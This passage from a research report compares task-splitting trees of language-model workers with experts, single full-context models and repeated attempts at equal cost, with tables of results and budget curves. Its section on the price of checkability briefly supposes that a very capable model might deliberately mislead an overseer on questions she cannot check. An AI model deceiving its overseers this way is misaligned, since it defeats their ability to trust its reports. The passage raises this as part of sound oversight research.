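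METR measured this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It concluded that people needed about 16 hours for each 1 percent reduction in training time, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind past entries. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500. METR then let several agents spend up to $10,000 each, including the cost of their experiments. The crossover budget was $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5.

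These figures depend heavily on the assumed price of human progress:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Crossover for Opus 4.8 | Crossover for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The crossover for Opus 4.8 is 120 times as large in the last row as in the first, although the agent's results are identical. At the lowest price, GPT-5.5 moves slightly ahead. METR's estimate of human effort is also probably too low, since it leaves out most of the time people spent thinking about ideas and the research they borrowed from. Anyone who compares a tree with an expert on the same budget faces this uncertainty too and should report the result at several wages.

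METR warned in July 2026 that the crossover would disappear once agents did better than people at every budget. By October this had happened on at least some research tasks. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with 24 experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing data to train a language model. The person or model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran every experiment on a single GPU. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of GPU time.

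Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. If an expert needed all 40 GPU-hours to reach her final score, Opus 5.5 would typically reach it in about 17. Its advantage in final scores was much smaller, at 1.14 times the experts' improvement over a simple starting solution.

The experts didn't catch up as the budget grew. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut every run short at various points, the efficiency of Opus 5.5 stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 times the experts' from 10 hours onwards. However, these were 40-hour attempts cut short, and an expert with only 10 hours might have planned differently. On the four tasks where they plotted scores against cost, Opus 5.5 did better for less money throughout, so there was no crossover budget. For this situation, METR suggests measuring how many times as much as the model a person has to spend to reach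 the same score.

In some ways the baseline favoured the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn took the best human attempt on each task, but averaged six attempts by each model. A buyer can't know beforehand which expert will do best, and with 24 experts for eight tasks, finding the best attempt meant paying for about three per task. The experts also got 4 to 16 paid hours to read about the field before they started. But they couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results, as a working researcher can. The tasks also gave quick and reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of two other models fell by about half, although the sample was too small to be sure of the drop.

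The two sides also spent very different amounts of money, even though their compute was equal. An average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, mostly because of the expert's pay. Jaffe and Sherburn held GPU time equal, which at $2.50 an hour came to at most about $100 on each side, or 1 percent of the expert's total. Equal GPU time suited their purpose, which was to predict how fast AI research will go when computing power is the bottleneck. For the price of one expert attempt, a buyer could instead run Opus 5.5 about 32 times and keep the best result.

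None of these agents was a tree, but the results change which baselines a tree has to beat. On tasks like these, a tree could outperform an expert on the same budget and still do worse than a single model that costs a thirtieth as much.

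## Comparing a tree with one model that sees everything

In a full-context comparison, a tree is compared with a single call to the same model, which reads all the material and has the same total budget. Any difference in accuracy therefore comes from splitting the task. A comparison with an expert can't isolate the effect of splitting, because her skill and pay differ from those of the tree's workers.

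The material has to fit in the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. GPT-5, released in 2025, could take 272,000 tokens, or roughly 200,000 words. For anything longer, the closest substitute is a single agent that reads the material in parts and keeps notes.

### Why an ideal reader does at least as well

Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason to expect the single model to win. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single model can see, and M the messages that agents in a team pass to one another. The argument has three steps:

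- The messages are a function of the full context, possibly with some randomness: M = g(C).
- Processing can't add information about the answer, so I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M). This is the data processing inequality, a standard theorem. I(Y; C) is the mutual information between Y and C, or how much seeing C reduces uncertainty about Y on average.
- An ideal reader of the full context therefore makes no more errors than an ideal reader of the messages: P(C) ≤ P(M), where P is the lowest achievable probability of error.

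The last step has a simple proof. A reader of the full context can do whatever someone does with the messages, because she can write the same messages herself and then follow the same rule.

For example, suppose a contract could expire on any of four equally likely dates. The full text gives the date, which provides two bits of information. If a worker's summary rules out only two of the dates, it provides one bit, and even the best reader of the summary will be right only half the time. No amount of reasoning further up the tree can recover what the summary left out.

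Ao and colleagues proved a version of this for decisions. They showed that without new outside information, no network of delegates can beat a central decision-maker who has the same information and makes ideal use of it (as described in Anchan and Sen, 2026, *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*).

### When workers find something new

The inequality doesn't apply if a worker learns something that the single model never sees, because the messages are then no longer a function of C. For example, if the workers can search the web and the single model can't, their messages may contain facts that are missing from C. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) makes the same distinction. In a closed system, information about the evidence can't increase from one round of discussion to the next, but a new source with direct access to the evidence can add information.

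According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, a team can gain information only if its members' private evidence reveals something about the answer that the shared material doesn't. That evidence may be informative only when combined. Suppose three workers each see one coin toss and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. Any two tosses reveal nothing about the answer, but all three determine it. The workers still have to report what they saw, and someone has to combine the reports correctly.

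This exception doesn't help a tree in a fair comparison, because an experimenter who gives the tree's workers a search tool should give the full-context model one too. In most trees for factored cognition, the workers receive pieces of material that the full-context model has in full, so their messages are a function of that model's input.

### Information and computation

The argument is weakest where it assumes an ideal reader. The question "What is 351 × 5019?" contains all the information needed to determine its answer, but someone still has to do the multiplication. Splitting it into smaller multiplications makes each piece easy enough for one worker, even though it adds no information.

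Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes that a real model improves with more samples or longer reasoning on the same material, and that communication between agents is another way to use computation. The inequality therefore doesn't determine which method will do better with equal tokens. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) calls the inequality "not a method-selection theorem". One of the paper's examples is a long row of zeros containing a single 1. The full row shows where the 1 is, but someone who has time to look at only part of it may not find the 1.

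Splitting can also reduce computation. A model that works in one long sequence attends to all the earlier text each time it writes a token. A model that calls itself on subtasks attends only to the current subtask, as *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) explains. If the history is 100,000 tokens long and the current subtask takes up 5,000, the attention computation per token falls to about a twentieth.

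Real models also make more mistakes as their contexts fill up. Anchan and Sen call this loss an attention tax and weigh it against a handoff tax, the loss each time one agent summarises its work for the next. Their example is an agent that checks a ledger one transaction at a time and succeeds only if it gets every step right. Each transaction adds 400 tokens to its context. The chance of failing a step is about 1 percent for a fresh agent, 5 percent by the 22nd transaction and 19 percent by the hundredth. Each handoff reduces the chance of overall success by about 2 percent.

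Under those illustrative figures, a single agent succeeds on a ledger of six transactions 92 percent of the time. A relay of agents that each check five transactions succeeds 91 percent of the time, because the handoff can introduce an error and splitting so short a ledger helps little. For 20 transactions, the single agent succeeds 57 percent of the time and the relay 71 percent. For 100, the single agent almost never succeeds, while the relay still does 16 percent of the time.

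Anchan and Sen then measured both taxes for one real model on a ledger task, giving the single agent and the relay the same thinking budget per step. They predicted that the relay would overtake the single agent at a depth of 10 steps. The relay won at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and its success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction each time. They didn't test any ledger shorter than 20 steps, so the results don't show the depth at which the relay starts to win.

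They also cite a more extreme case, in which Meyerson and colleagues solved a million-move puzzle without error by giving each move to fresh agents and having them vote. An ideal reader would gain nothing from this arrangement.

### Five kinds of team against one model

Tran and Kiela tested their argument with Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and two versions of Gemini 2.5 (Flash and Pro). The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets of multi-hop questions, which require linking several facts. They compared a single model with five kinds of team:

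- Sequential: a planner lists ordered steps, a worker does each one and passes the result on, and an aggregator gives the answer.
- Parallel subtasks: a planner writes independent subtasks, workers do them at the same time, and an aggregator combines the results.
- Roles: two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic all work on the whole question.
- Debate: two models answer and criticise each other, and a judge chooses.
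- Ensemble: several models answer the whole question and a judge chooses, which is a form of repeated attempts.

Each method had the same cap on thinking tokens. These are the average percentages of correct answers over the four models and two question sets:

| Thinking-token cap | Single model | Sequential | Parallel subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
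| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The single model leads at every cap except 100 tokens, where the sequential team leads but Tran and Kiela say no method produces useful reasoning. Most of the team's advantage comes from the Gemini models, on which its lead averages 12.7 points, compared with 2.1 on the other two models. The budgets at that cap also weren't really equal. On FRAMES, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reported thinking tokens were 281 for the sequential team and 84 for the single model.

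At the higher caps, all the methods stopped well short of their limits. With a cap of 10,000, Qwen answered 27.1 percent of the MuSiQue questions correctly on its own, using 1,462 thinking tokens on average. The parallel-subtask team got 25.4 percent with 3,510 tokens, and debate got 24.4 percent with 4,465. Since the single model scored higher with fewer tokens, these results rule out a gain for those teams at that budget. However, they don't show what a single model could do with all 10,000 tokens, because an experimenter could have used the rest for more attempts and a vote.

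In one exception, on MuSiQue with a cap of 5,000, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 41.9 to 47.0 percent but used about three times as many reported thinking tokens. Asking the single model to consider several interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5 percent with about half as many reported thinking tokens as debate.

### What the token caps left out

Tran and Kiela counted only thinking tokens, not prompts or final answers, which helped the teams. In the sequential team, for example, every worker read the question, the full plan and all the earlier results, and none of that reading counted. Neither did the text that workers wrote for one another. If total tokens had been matched, the single model could have done more thinking or made more attempts.

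It is unclear how much thinking Gemini did. When Tran and Kiela allowed Gemini 2.5 Flash 10,000 thinking tokens per MuSiQue question, Google's service reported that the single model used an average of 1,687. The visible reasoning was only about 251 words long, or an estimated 359 tokens, and was almost exactly the same length when the cap was 1,000 tokens.

With a cap of 1,000, the service reported nearly equal numbers of thinking tokens, 637 for the single model and 599 for the sequential team. But the team's visible reasoning was about twice as long, at an estimated 721 tokens to the single model's 354. Tran and Kiela matched the requested budgets because those were the only figures they could control. The result doesn't depend on Gemini, though. On Qwen and DeepSeek, where they could count the tokens themselves, the single model led the sequential team by an average of about 5 points with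 a cap of 1,000 or 10,000.

### What the experiment says about trees

These teams weren't trees of the kind Ought studied, because every worker saw the original question. The prompts also contained no documents, so there was no long text to divide, and the models had to answer from what they had learned in training.

This also weakens the link between the experiment and the theory. The aggregator read the original question as well as the workers' messages, so it had at least as much information about the answer as the question contained. By the data processing argument, ideal readers would therefore tie. The single model's lead must come from a difference between how well real models reason alone and how well they reason in a team.

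Tran and Kiela compared answers to individual MuSiQue questions with a cap of 1,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 questions correctly only as a single model and 72 only as a sequential team. In 23 of the 124, the team's reasoning contained the correct answer but its final answer left it out. The single model made the same mistake in 9 of the 72. The team also considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which helped when it found something the single model had missed and hurt when it strayed from the question.

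They also tested whether a team becomes more useful when a single model can't use its context properly. For this test they used Qwen on MuSiQue, again with 1,000 thinking tokens:

| Change to the model's reasoning | Single model | Sequential team |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 22.9% |
| 70% of words deleted | 22.9% | 21.5% |
| 70% of words masked | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| 70% of tokens replaced at random | 20.0% | 22.5% |
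| 30 irrelevant sentences added | 25.6% | 23.3% |

The team overtook the single model when the experimenters masked or replaced most of the reasoning the model had just written, leaving the question intact. With most of its reasoning replaced at random, the single model scored 20.0 percent, the same as it had with a cap of 100 thinking tokens. The test therefore suggests that a team copes better with badly corrupted reasoning, but it gives little reason to think that a team copes better with a long document.

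### How much survives a summary

A tree that divides up a long task loses some of what its workers discover. He estimated how much in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, whose cost formula appeared earlier. The quantity of interest is the expected number of findings, such as facts or test results, that reach the agent writing the final answer:

Y = C^k × μ^(k − 1) × N^(1 − δ)

N is the number of findings and k is the number of tiers. With one tier, a single agent takes in everything, and with two, it receives summaries from helpers. The other symbols are constants that He estimated from records of real agents:

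- C = 0.571 is the chance that a single finding survives one summary. In 550 searches that returned exactly one result, the agent mentioned the result in its next turn 57.1 percent of the time.
- δ = 0.34 describes crowding. An agent is less likely ever to use a web page if many others are already in its context when it finds that page. This estimate comes from 98,768 pages in 600 research sessions.
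- μ = 0.939 is the chance that a helper does what its brief asked. About one brief in sixteen went wrong in 1,012 records of agent teams, although nearly all the evidence for the exact rate comes from one software framework.

With 100 findings, a single agent keeps about 11.9 (0.571 × 100^0.66). With two tiers, where ten helpers each summarise ten findings, about 6.4 reach the top.

The smaller contexts don't help, even though each helper keeps a larger share of what it reads, about 26 percent compared with 12 percent for the single agent. The ten summaries then crowd one another at the top, where 74 percent of the findings in them are lost. In this formula, crowding causes the same loss in two small steps as in one large step, so each extra tier only adds another chance to lose findings. Splitting would preserve more findings if a summary kept nearly everything up to some batch size, and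 a tree should then use batches of that size.

### Why two tiers can still win at equal cost

The example gave both arrangements the same 100 findings, but two tiers are cheaper to run because no agent has to keep rereading a long record. At equal cost, they can therefore investigate more. Putting He's two formulas together gives these figures:

| Findings one agent can take in | Findings two tiers can take in at the same cost | Survivors, one agent | Survivors, two tiers |
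|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 194 | 11.9 | 9.9 |
| 403 | 1,040 | 30 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 3,040 | 55 | 61 |

Two tiers overtake the single agent at 403 findings. This number is uncertain. It ranges from 294 to 570 under other estimates of μ, and would fall to 246 if helpers never misunderstood a brief. The calculation also assumes that there is always more worth finding. If a contract has only 100 relevant clauses, being able to read 194 doesn't help, and the single agent keeps more of the 100.

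The number of surviving findings is also a poor guide to accuracy. When a worker returns 1,505,700 as the answer to 300 × 5019, none of her intermediate steps survive, and nobody needs them. Likewise, a tree that counts the complaints in 10,000 letters can discard every letter and still return the right total. Other questions depend on a single fact, and keeping 30 findings doesn't help if that fact isn't among them.

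The estimate of C has a related problem. It counts a search result as lost even if the agent ignored it because it was useless, as He acknowledges. Workers in a tree ask sub-questions in order to use the answers, so they will probably use more than 57 percent of them.

He thinks the main advantage of a tree is protection from errors. A single agent with 100 findings in its context has 100 chances to read something false, while the agent at the top of a tree, which reads ten summaries, has ten. If each item is wrong 2 percent of the time, the chance of no errors is 13 percent for the single agent and 82 percent for the agent at the top of the tree. But a summary based on ten findings could easily be wrong more often than a single finding. The calculation also treats one false item as a total failure, which He admits is too harsh.

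### Inputs too long for one reader to use well

Splitting has its best chance of beating a full-context model on long documents. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, divide the possible losses of a split system into three factors. Some of the answer may depend on connections between chunks, the workers may make mistakes within their chunks, and the aggregator may combine their results badly. If the system keeps 95 percent of the achievable score after the first loss, 90 percent of the remainder after the second and 95 percent of that after the third, it ends up with about 81 percent. It then beats a single model that scores below that level because the text is long.

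They tested this on inputs of 128,000 tokens, with chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. The ranges show how much the score depended on chunk size:

| Task (score out of 100) | GPT-4o mini, whole | GPT-4o mini, split | Llama 70B, whole | Llama 70B, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value in a list | 60 | 98–100 | 15 | 91–100 |
| Find a number by its rank, such as the second smallest | 11 | 45–55 | 9 | 39–57 |
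| Answer open questions about a text | 23 | 22–42 | 56 | 41–63 |
| Identify a hidden speaker in a script | 19 | 12–18 | 18 | 4–17 |

Splitting helped a lot on the first two tasks. On the number task, both of these models scored higher with any chunk size than the stronger GPT-4o's 33 on the whole list. On the last task, splitting never helped, presumably because the clues to a speaker's identity are spread across the script.

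The question also has to be split correctly. For example, the task might be to find the second-smallest number in a long list. If each worker returned only the second-smallest number in its chunk, the chunks 1, 2, 9 and 5, 6, 7 would give 2 and 6, and the smallest number would be lost. In the experiment, a planning model wrote the instructions and avoided this by asking each worker for the two smallest numbers.

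Xu and colleagues give formulas for the cost but no measured prices. Both methods read the whole text once, so with the same model the split version should cost only slightly more. For example, if a 128,000-token input is split into eight chunks, each chunk produces a 200-token reply, and output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, writing and then reading the replies adds 7.5 percent to the cost of the input. That would not pay for another full-context attempt, so the gains in the table are close to equal-cost results.

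### Recursive language models

In a newer system, described in *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), the model decides how to split the input. The system stores the input in a programming environment and gives the model only its length, a short excerpt and instructions for accessing it. The model then writes code to search the text, cut it up and call another model on the pieces. This is much like Ought's pointers, which let a worker ask about a long book without reading it.

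With GPT-5 at the top and the cheaper GPT-5 mini answering the sub-questions, the results were:

| Task | Input length in tokens | GPT-5, whole input | Recursive, no sub-calls | Recursive, with sub-calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a code repository | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 ($0.13) | 58.0 ($0.18) | 62.0 ($0.11) |
| Research across 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0 (does not fit) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 91.3 ($0.99) |
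| OOLONG: label and count nearly every entry | 131,000 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 56.0 ($0.43) |
| OOLONG-Pairs: find matching pairs of entries | 32,000 | 0.1 ($0.16) | 43.9 ($0.69) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

On OOLONG, the recursive system scored 12 points higher than GPT-5 but cost three times as much, so the fair comparison is with a vote over three GPT-5 attempts, which the study didn't include. A vote would be unlikely to help GPT-5 much on OOLONG-Pairs, where it almost never found a correct pair. There, the recursive system could do something that the full-context model couldn't, even though the input fitted easily in GPT-5's context window.

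The column without sub-calls separates the effect of splitting the task from the effect of using code. On the first two tasks, most of the gain came from letting the model search the input with a program. Sub-calls made the biggest difference on OOLONG, where the model has to understand each entry and a keyword search isn't enough.

The cost figures are averages, and costs varied a lot between runs. The median run of the recursive system was cheaper than the median run of GPT-5, but a few runs in which the system had trouble finding an answer raised its average cost. Using the smaller model also made the system cheaper than it would have been with GPT-5 at every node.

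Zhang and colleagues also used GPT-5.2 to test problems that need long reasoning instead of long inputs. The recursive system raised the overall score from 38.7 to 50.6 percent, but the effect varied greatly by subject. The chess score rose from 36.6 to 93.0 percent, while the mathematics score fell from 26.0 to 5.6 percent. When the researchers added hints on how to split the problems, the overall score rose to 65.6 percent, and the score in every subject was higher than the single model's. This fits Ought's view that when a tree fails, it is usually because the workers didn't find the right way to divide the problem.

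*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026), a small replication, found less encouraging results. On OOLONG, recursion lowered Kimi K2's score from 86.6 to 60.0. DeepSeek v3.2's score rose from 0 to 42.1 with recursion, but it had scored 0 without recursion because it wrote long explanations instead of using the required format, even though it had found the answers. On a simple search task, both models were perfect when they read the whole text but made mistakes with recursion.

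Wang used only 20 questions per condition and ran each once, so the exact scores are unreliable. The OOLONG inputs were also at most half as long as those in the original study. Still, it makes sense that a model that already reads the whole text well has little to gain from splitting it. The studies that measured scores on long inputs used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may benefit from splitting only when inputs are longer or harder.

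### The price of checkability

Suppose a full-context model gets 90 of 100 questions right and a tree gets 80 at the same cost. If the aim is to get the most correct answers, the full-context model is better. But the purpose of a tree in scalable oversight is to let a person check work that she couldn't check as a whole. If she has no way to check the full-context answers, she doesn't know which ten are wrong. With the tree, she gives up 10 points of accuracy to get answers she can check, so the gap doesn't refute the case for using one.

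Whether the price is worth paying depends on how many errors she catches. In this example, suppose she catches 15 of the tree's 20 mistakes by looking at individual nodes and never rejects a correct answer. She ends up with 80 correct answers, 5 wrong ones that she believes, and 15 questions with no answer. With the full-context model, she has 90 correct answers and 10 wrong ones that she believes. If a correct answer is worth one point, a missing one nothing, and an undetected error costs L points, the tree is better when:

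80 − 5L > 90 − 10L

This means L has to be more than 2. For casual questions, an undetected error probably isn't that bad, so she should use the full-context model. For a decision about whether an AI system is safe to release, an undetected error could easily be much worse than that.

The calculation also assumes that the full-context model's errors are honest mistakes. An overseer may worry that a very capable model would mislead her on the questions she can't check. Its 90 percent accuracy on questions with known answers would then be weak evidence of its accuracy on those. This is the best reason to accept a tree that is much less accurate than the full-context model, but it applies only if she inspects the tree and can find its errors.

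A practical objection is that a company offering slower and less accurate answers will lose customers to one that doesn't, and customers will rarely notice the errors that checking prevented. In Wang's replication, recursion increased the time DeepSeek needed for a simple search from 3.6 to 89.3 seconds. Agents also rarely split their work, even when oversight isn't a concern. He found that only 7.8 percent of 7,244 sessions, mostly for coding, used a helper, and none of the helpers had helpers of their own.

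This objection is strongest for everyday use, where the price applies to millions of questions. A developer could still afford a tree for a few important decisions, or use one to check a full-context model's answer rather than to generate an answer. The developer needs to know the price in both cases, so experiments should report how much accuracy the tree loses at equal cost and how much more it costs to match the full-context model's accuracy, if it can.

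## Accuracy as a function of tree budget

Most of the comparisons so far test which method does better at one fixed budget. A budget curve plots a tree's accuracy against its total budget, with the node limit held fixed. It is the key test of the factored cognition hypothesis, because the hypothesis is about what happens as more work goes into a tree.

### Why one budget isn't enough

In the f(x, n) notation, the hypothesis keeps the worker H fixed and lets the number of calls n grow without limit. So if a tree gets 60 percent of a set of hard questions right, some larger tree built by the same rules should get more right, and so on until the answers are about as good as possible.

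A single score of 60 percent fits this prediction, but it also fits a tree that will never do better. Telling the two apart requires scores at several budgets. The time limit for each node has to stay the same throughout, since workers with more time might improve for reasons unrelated to splitting. The rules for building the tree should stay the same too, because the formal question allows only one algorithm. If the experimenter redesigns the tree at each budget, changes in the score may partly reflect the new design instead of the larger budget.

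Testing a finite range of budgets cannot establish how accuracy behaves beyond that range. A curve that is flat from 100 to 10,000 calls could rise again at a million, and a rising curve could level off just past the last budget tested. Ought's practical requirement, that solutions improve as resources increase, is easier to test because a tree can fail it within a range of budgets that an experimenter can afford.

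The hypothesis sets no limit on calls, so a tree that loses to a single model at equal cost doesn't refute it. If the tree scores 60 percent with 1,000 calls and the single model scores 80 percent at the same cost, the tree might still reach 80 percent with 100,000 calls. Winning at one budget is weak evidence for the hypothesis because the lead may disappear at higher budgets, as the AI agents' lead did in RE-Bench.

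### Four shapes of curve

Ought asked how anyone could be confident that adding people would improve a solution, and wouldn't stop making a difference or even hurt beyond some point. Those possibilities correspond to rising, flat and falling curves. In this invented example, three different trees start from the same score, and the last row is a vote among repeated attempts at the whole question:

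| Percentage correct, by total calls | 17 | 170 | 1,700 | 17,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree A | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Tree B | 50 | 62 | 63 | 63 |
| Tree C | 50 | 58 | 51 | 40 |
| Repeated attempts | 60 | 66 | 68 | 68 |

Tree A's curve matches the hypothesis's prediction and crosses the curve for repeated attempts somewhere between 170 and 1,700 calls. Below that budget, repeated attempts are the better choice. Above it, the tree correctly answers questions that voting apparently can't, which is an especially interesting result for this kind of experiment.

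Tree B's accuracy levels off at 63 percent. Problems with the questions, such as errors in the answer key, might explain this, so it is useful to compare an expert's score on the same questions. If the expert scores 95 percent, the tree is limiting accuracy. Even then, the result is evidence against only one way of splitting questions, and a better way might exceed 63 percent.

Tree C becomes less accurate as it grows, perhaps because mistakes accumulate faster than the extra work can correct them. This result is less damaging than it looks, because the definition of f allows *at most* n calls, so the experimenter could stop the tree at 170 calls and keep its accuracy at 58 percent. A falling curve therefore shows that the tree uses its budget badly. Once the experimenter fixes that, the curve should be at worst flat, and the important question is whether it can rise.

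Curves are also easier to read if workers who have only the node limit get most of the questions wrong. If they score 95 percent, even a perfect tree can add only 5 points.

### Four ways to spend a larger budget

A tree can use extra budget in several ways, and they don't test the same thing. The 13-node tree used earlier takes 17 calls of 90 seconds. Each of these changes roughly triples its total work:

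| Change | Nodes | Calls | Worker-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 17 | 25.5 |
| Depth: one more level of sub-questions | 40 | 53 | 79.5 |
| Breadth: six sub-questions each instead of three | 43 | 50 | 75 |
| Votes: three workers at every node | 13 | 51 | 76.5 |
| Time: 270 seconds per call instead of 90 | 13 | 17 | 76.5 |

Increasing the tree's depth or breadth tests the hypothesis most directly, because it adds small pieces of work. Giving each worker more time relaxes the limit that the experiment is about. With enough time, one worker could read everything and answer alone. With language models, this can happen by accident if the experimenter doesn't cap their output.

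Adding votes leaves each worker's time limit unchanged, but it mainly removes slips. If a worker can usually answer a node's question, three workers will answer it more reliably. If no worker can answer it in 90 seconds, more votes won't help, and the tree needs a better split. An experimenter who adds levels and votes together can't tell which raised the score, so she should hold the number of votes fixed while she changes the depth, then do the reverse.

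More nodes also give a tree more chances for error. *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, a 2026 analysis of recursive calls, considers two extreme cases. In the worst case, the final answer is right only if every leaf is right and every level combines the answers correctly. With three sub-questions per node, 95 percent accuracy at each leaf and perfect combining, the final answer is right 86 percent of the time with one level of splitting, 63 percent with two and 25 percent with three. In the best case, a single leaf holds the answer and a program passes it up the tree unchanged, so accuracy stays at 95 percent however large the tree is. Looking up a fact is like the best case, and counting things across a whole document is closer to the worst.

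### What votes do to a 13-node tree

Suppose each node in the 13-node tree answers a yes-or-no question and is right 95 percent of the time. If a mistake anywhere makes the final answer wrong, the tree succeeds with probability 0.95¹³, or about 51 percent.

If three workers handle every node and the majority decides, each node is right 99.3 percent of the time:

0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 0.99275

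The whole tree then succeeds with probability 0.99275¹³, or 91 percent. Running the whole tree three times and voting on the final answers also takes 51 calls but succeeds only 52 percent of the time. Voting removes most of the errors when each answer is right 95 percent of the time, but hardly any when each is right barely more than half the time.

Votes alone can raise a tree's accuracy by 40 points without making it deeper. The split also contributes to this gain, since it creates the nodes to vote on. But the gain doesn't show whether a larger tree can answer harder questions.

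The calculation also assumes that workers make mistakes independently, but copies of one model often make the same mistake. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) represents this with a shared failure that sometimes raises every worker's error rate. In a simple version for the 13-node tree, every worker gives the same wrong answer at 3 percent of nodes, and independent errors account for the other 2 points of the 5 percent error rate.

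| Chance that the tree is right | One run | Three votes per node | Vote among three whole runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors independent | 51% | 91% | 52% |
| Three of the five points shared | 51% | 66% | 58% |
| All errors shared | 51% | 51% | 51% |

In the middle row, the tree's accuracy cannot exceed 0.97¹³, or 67 percent, no matter how many votes are taken. Its budget curve would rise quickly and then flatten, even though the tree's design and its workers' average accuracy are the same as in the first row. An experimenter can check for correlated errors by running the same node several times and counting how often two answers are both wrong. If errors are independent, both should be wrong at about one node in 400.

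The 2024 study *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* found that additional votes helped on easy questions and hurt on difficult ones, so accuracy over a whole dataset could rise and then fall as votes were added. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and a model is right 85 percent of the time on half the questions and 40 percent of the time on the other half. Its average accuracy under majority voting is 62.5 percent with one vote, 64.6 with three, 63.0 with nine and 58.7 with 21.

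Accuracy also depends on how votes are passed up the tree. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* compares one supervisor who receives nine votes with three group leaders who receive three votes each. If the leaders pass up their counts, the supervisor reaches the same verdict as if it had received all nine votes directly. If they pass up only their group's majority, some information is lost, and accuracy drops from 90 to 88 percent when workers are independently right 70 percent of the time.

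### Slow growth on a logarithmic axis

Researchers usually plot accuracy against the logarithm of the budget, so that 10, 100 and 1,000 calls are equally far apart. On such a chart, a straight rising line means that each equal gain in accuracy takes more calls than the last, even though the line looks like steady progress. Suppose a tree scores 50 percent with 17 calls and gains 5 points every time its budget doubles. It reaches 55 percent with 17 more calls. Getting from 90 to 95 percent takes another 4,352 calls, 256 times as many for the same gain.

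Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) discusses a widely shared chart of the "reasoning" models that OpenAI introduced in 2024, in which o3 scored far higher than its predecessor, o1, on a set of puzzles. But the high-compute version of o3 cost about $3,000 per puzzle and used more than 1,000 times as much compute as the low-compute version of o1, and nobody had tested the two models at the same cost. Repeated attempts, with a checker to pick out any right answer, also produce a nearly straight line on a log-x chart between roughly 20 and 80 percent accuracy. A straight line for a tree is therefore no evidence that the tree does better than repeated attempts unless the chart also includes a line for them.

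Forethought considers a steeper curve or a higher plateau more impressive than a curve that has only moved to the left. A shift to the left means that a tree needs a smaller budget to reach the same accuracy, while a higher plateau means that it can reach an accuracy that no budget allowed before. A logarithmic budget axis is reasonable for showing how accurate trees can become, since the hypothesis allows any n. To show what budget each accuracy requires, the experimenter should also label the points with the dollars or hours they took.

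### Measured curves for single agents

The most thorough curves available are for single agents that don't split their work. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens per run. Most of the researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The agents could keep working after submitting an answer and submit again. When a run's record grew too long, the software replaced the older part with a summary.

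For most benchmarks, a run's score is zero until its first correct submission and one from then on. The curve shows the average score over all runs. If three of five runs on a task first succeed after 1, 3 and 8 million tokens and the other two never succeed, the curve rises to 20 percent at 1 million tokens, 40 percent at 3 million and 60 percent at 8 million.

These curves can't fall, because a run still counts as correct even if the model later replaces a right answer with a wrong one. In half the runs of the main experiment, the model received feedback on whether each submission was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues rescored the other runs by their first or last submission, scores dropped on most benchmarks. A tree has to return one answer, so its curve should be based on that answer.

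| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Tested budget | Average gain in points | Budget where ten short runs overtake one long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 9–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 5–10 million |
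| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 23–30 million |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 23,000 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied a lot between models, and FrontierMath had only 12 tasks. In the last column, ten runs split the budget of a single run, and a task counts as solved if any of them succeeds, so someone would still have to recognise the right answer.

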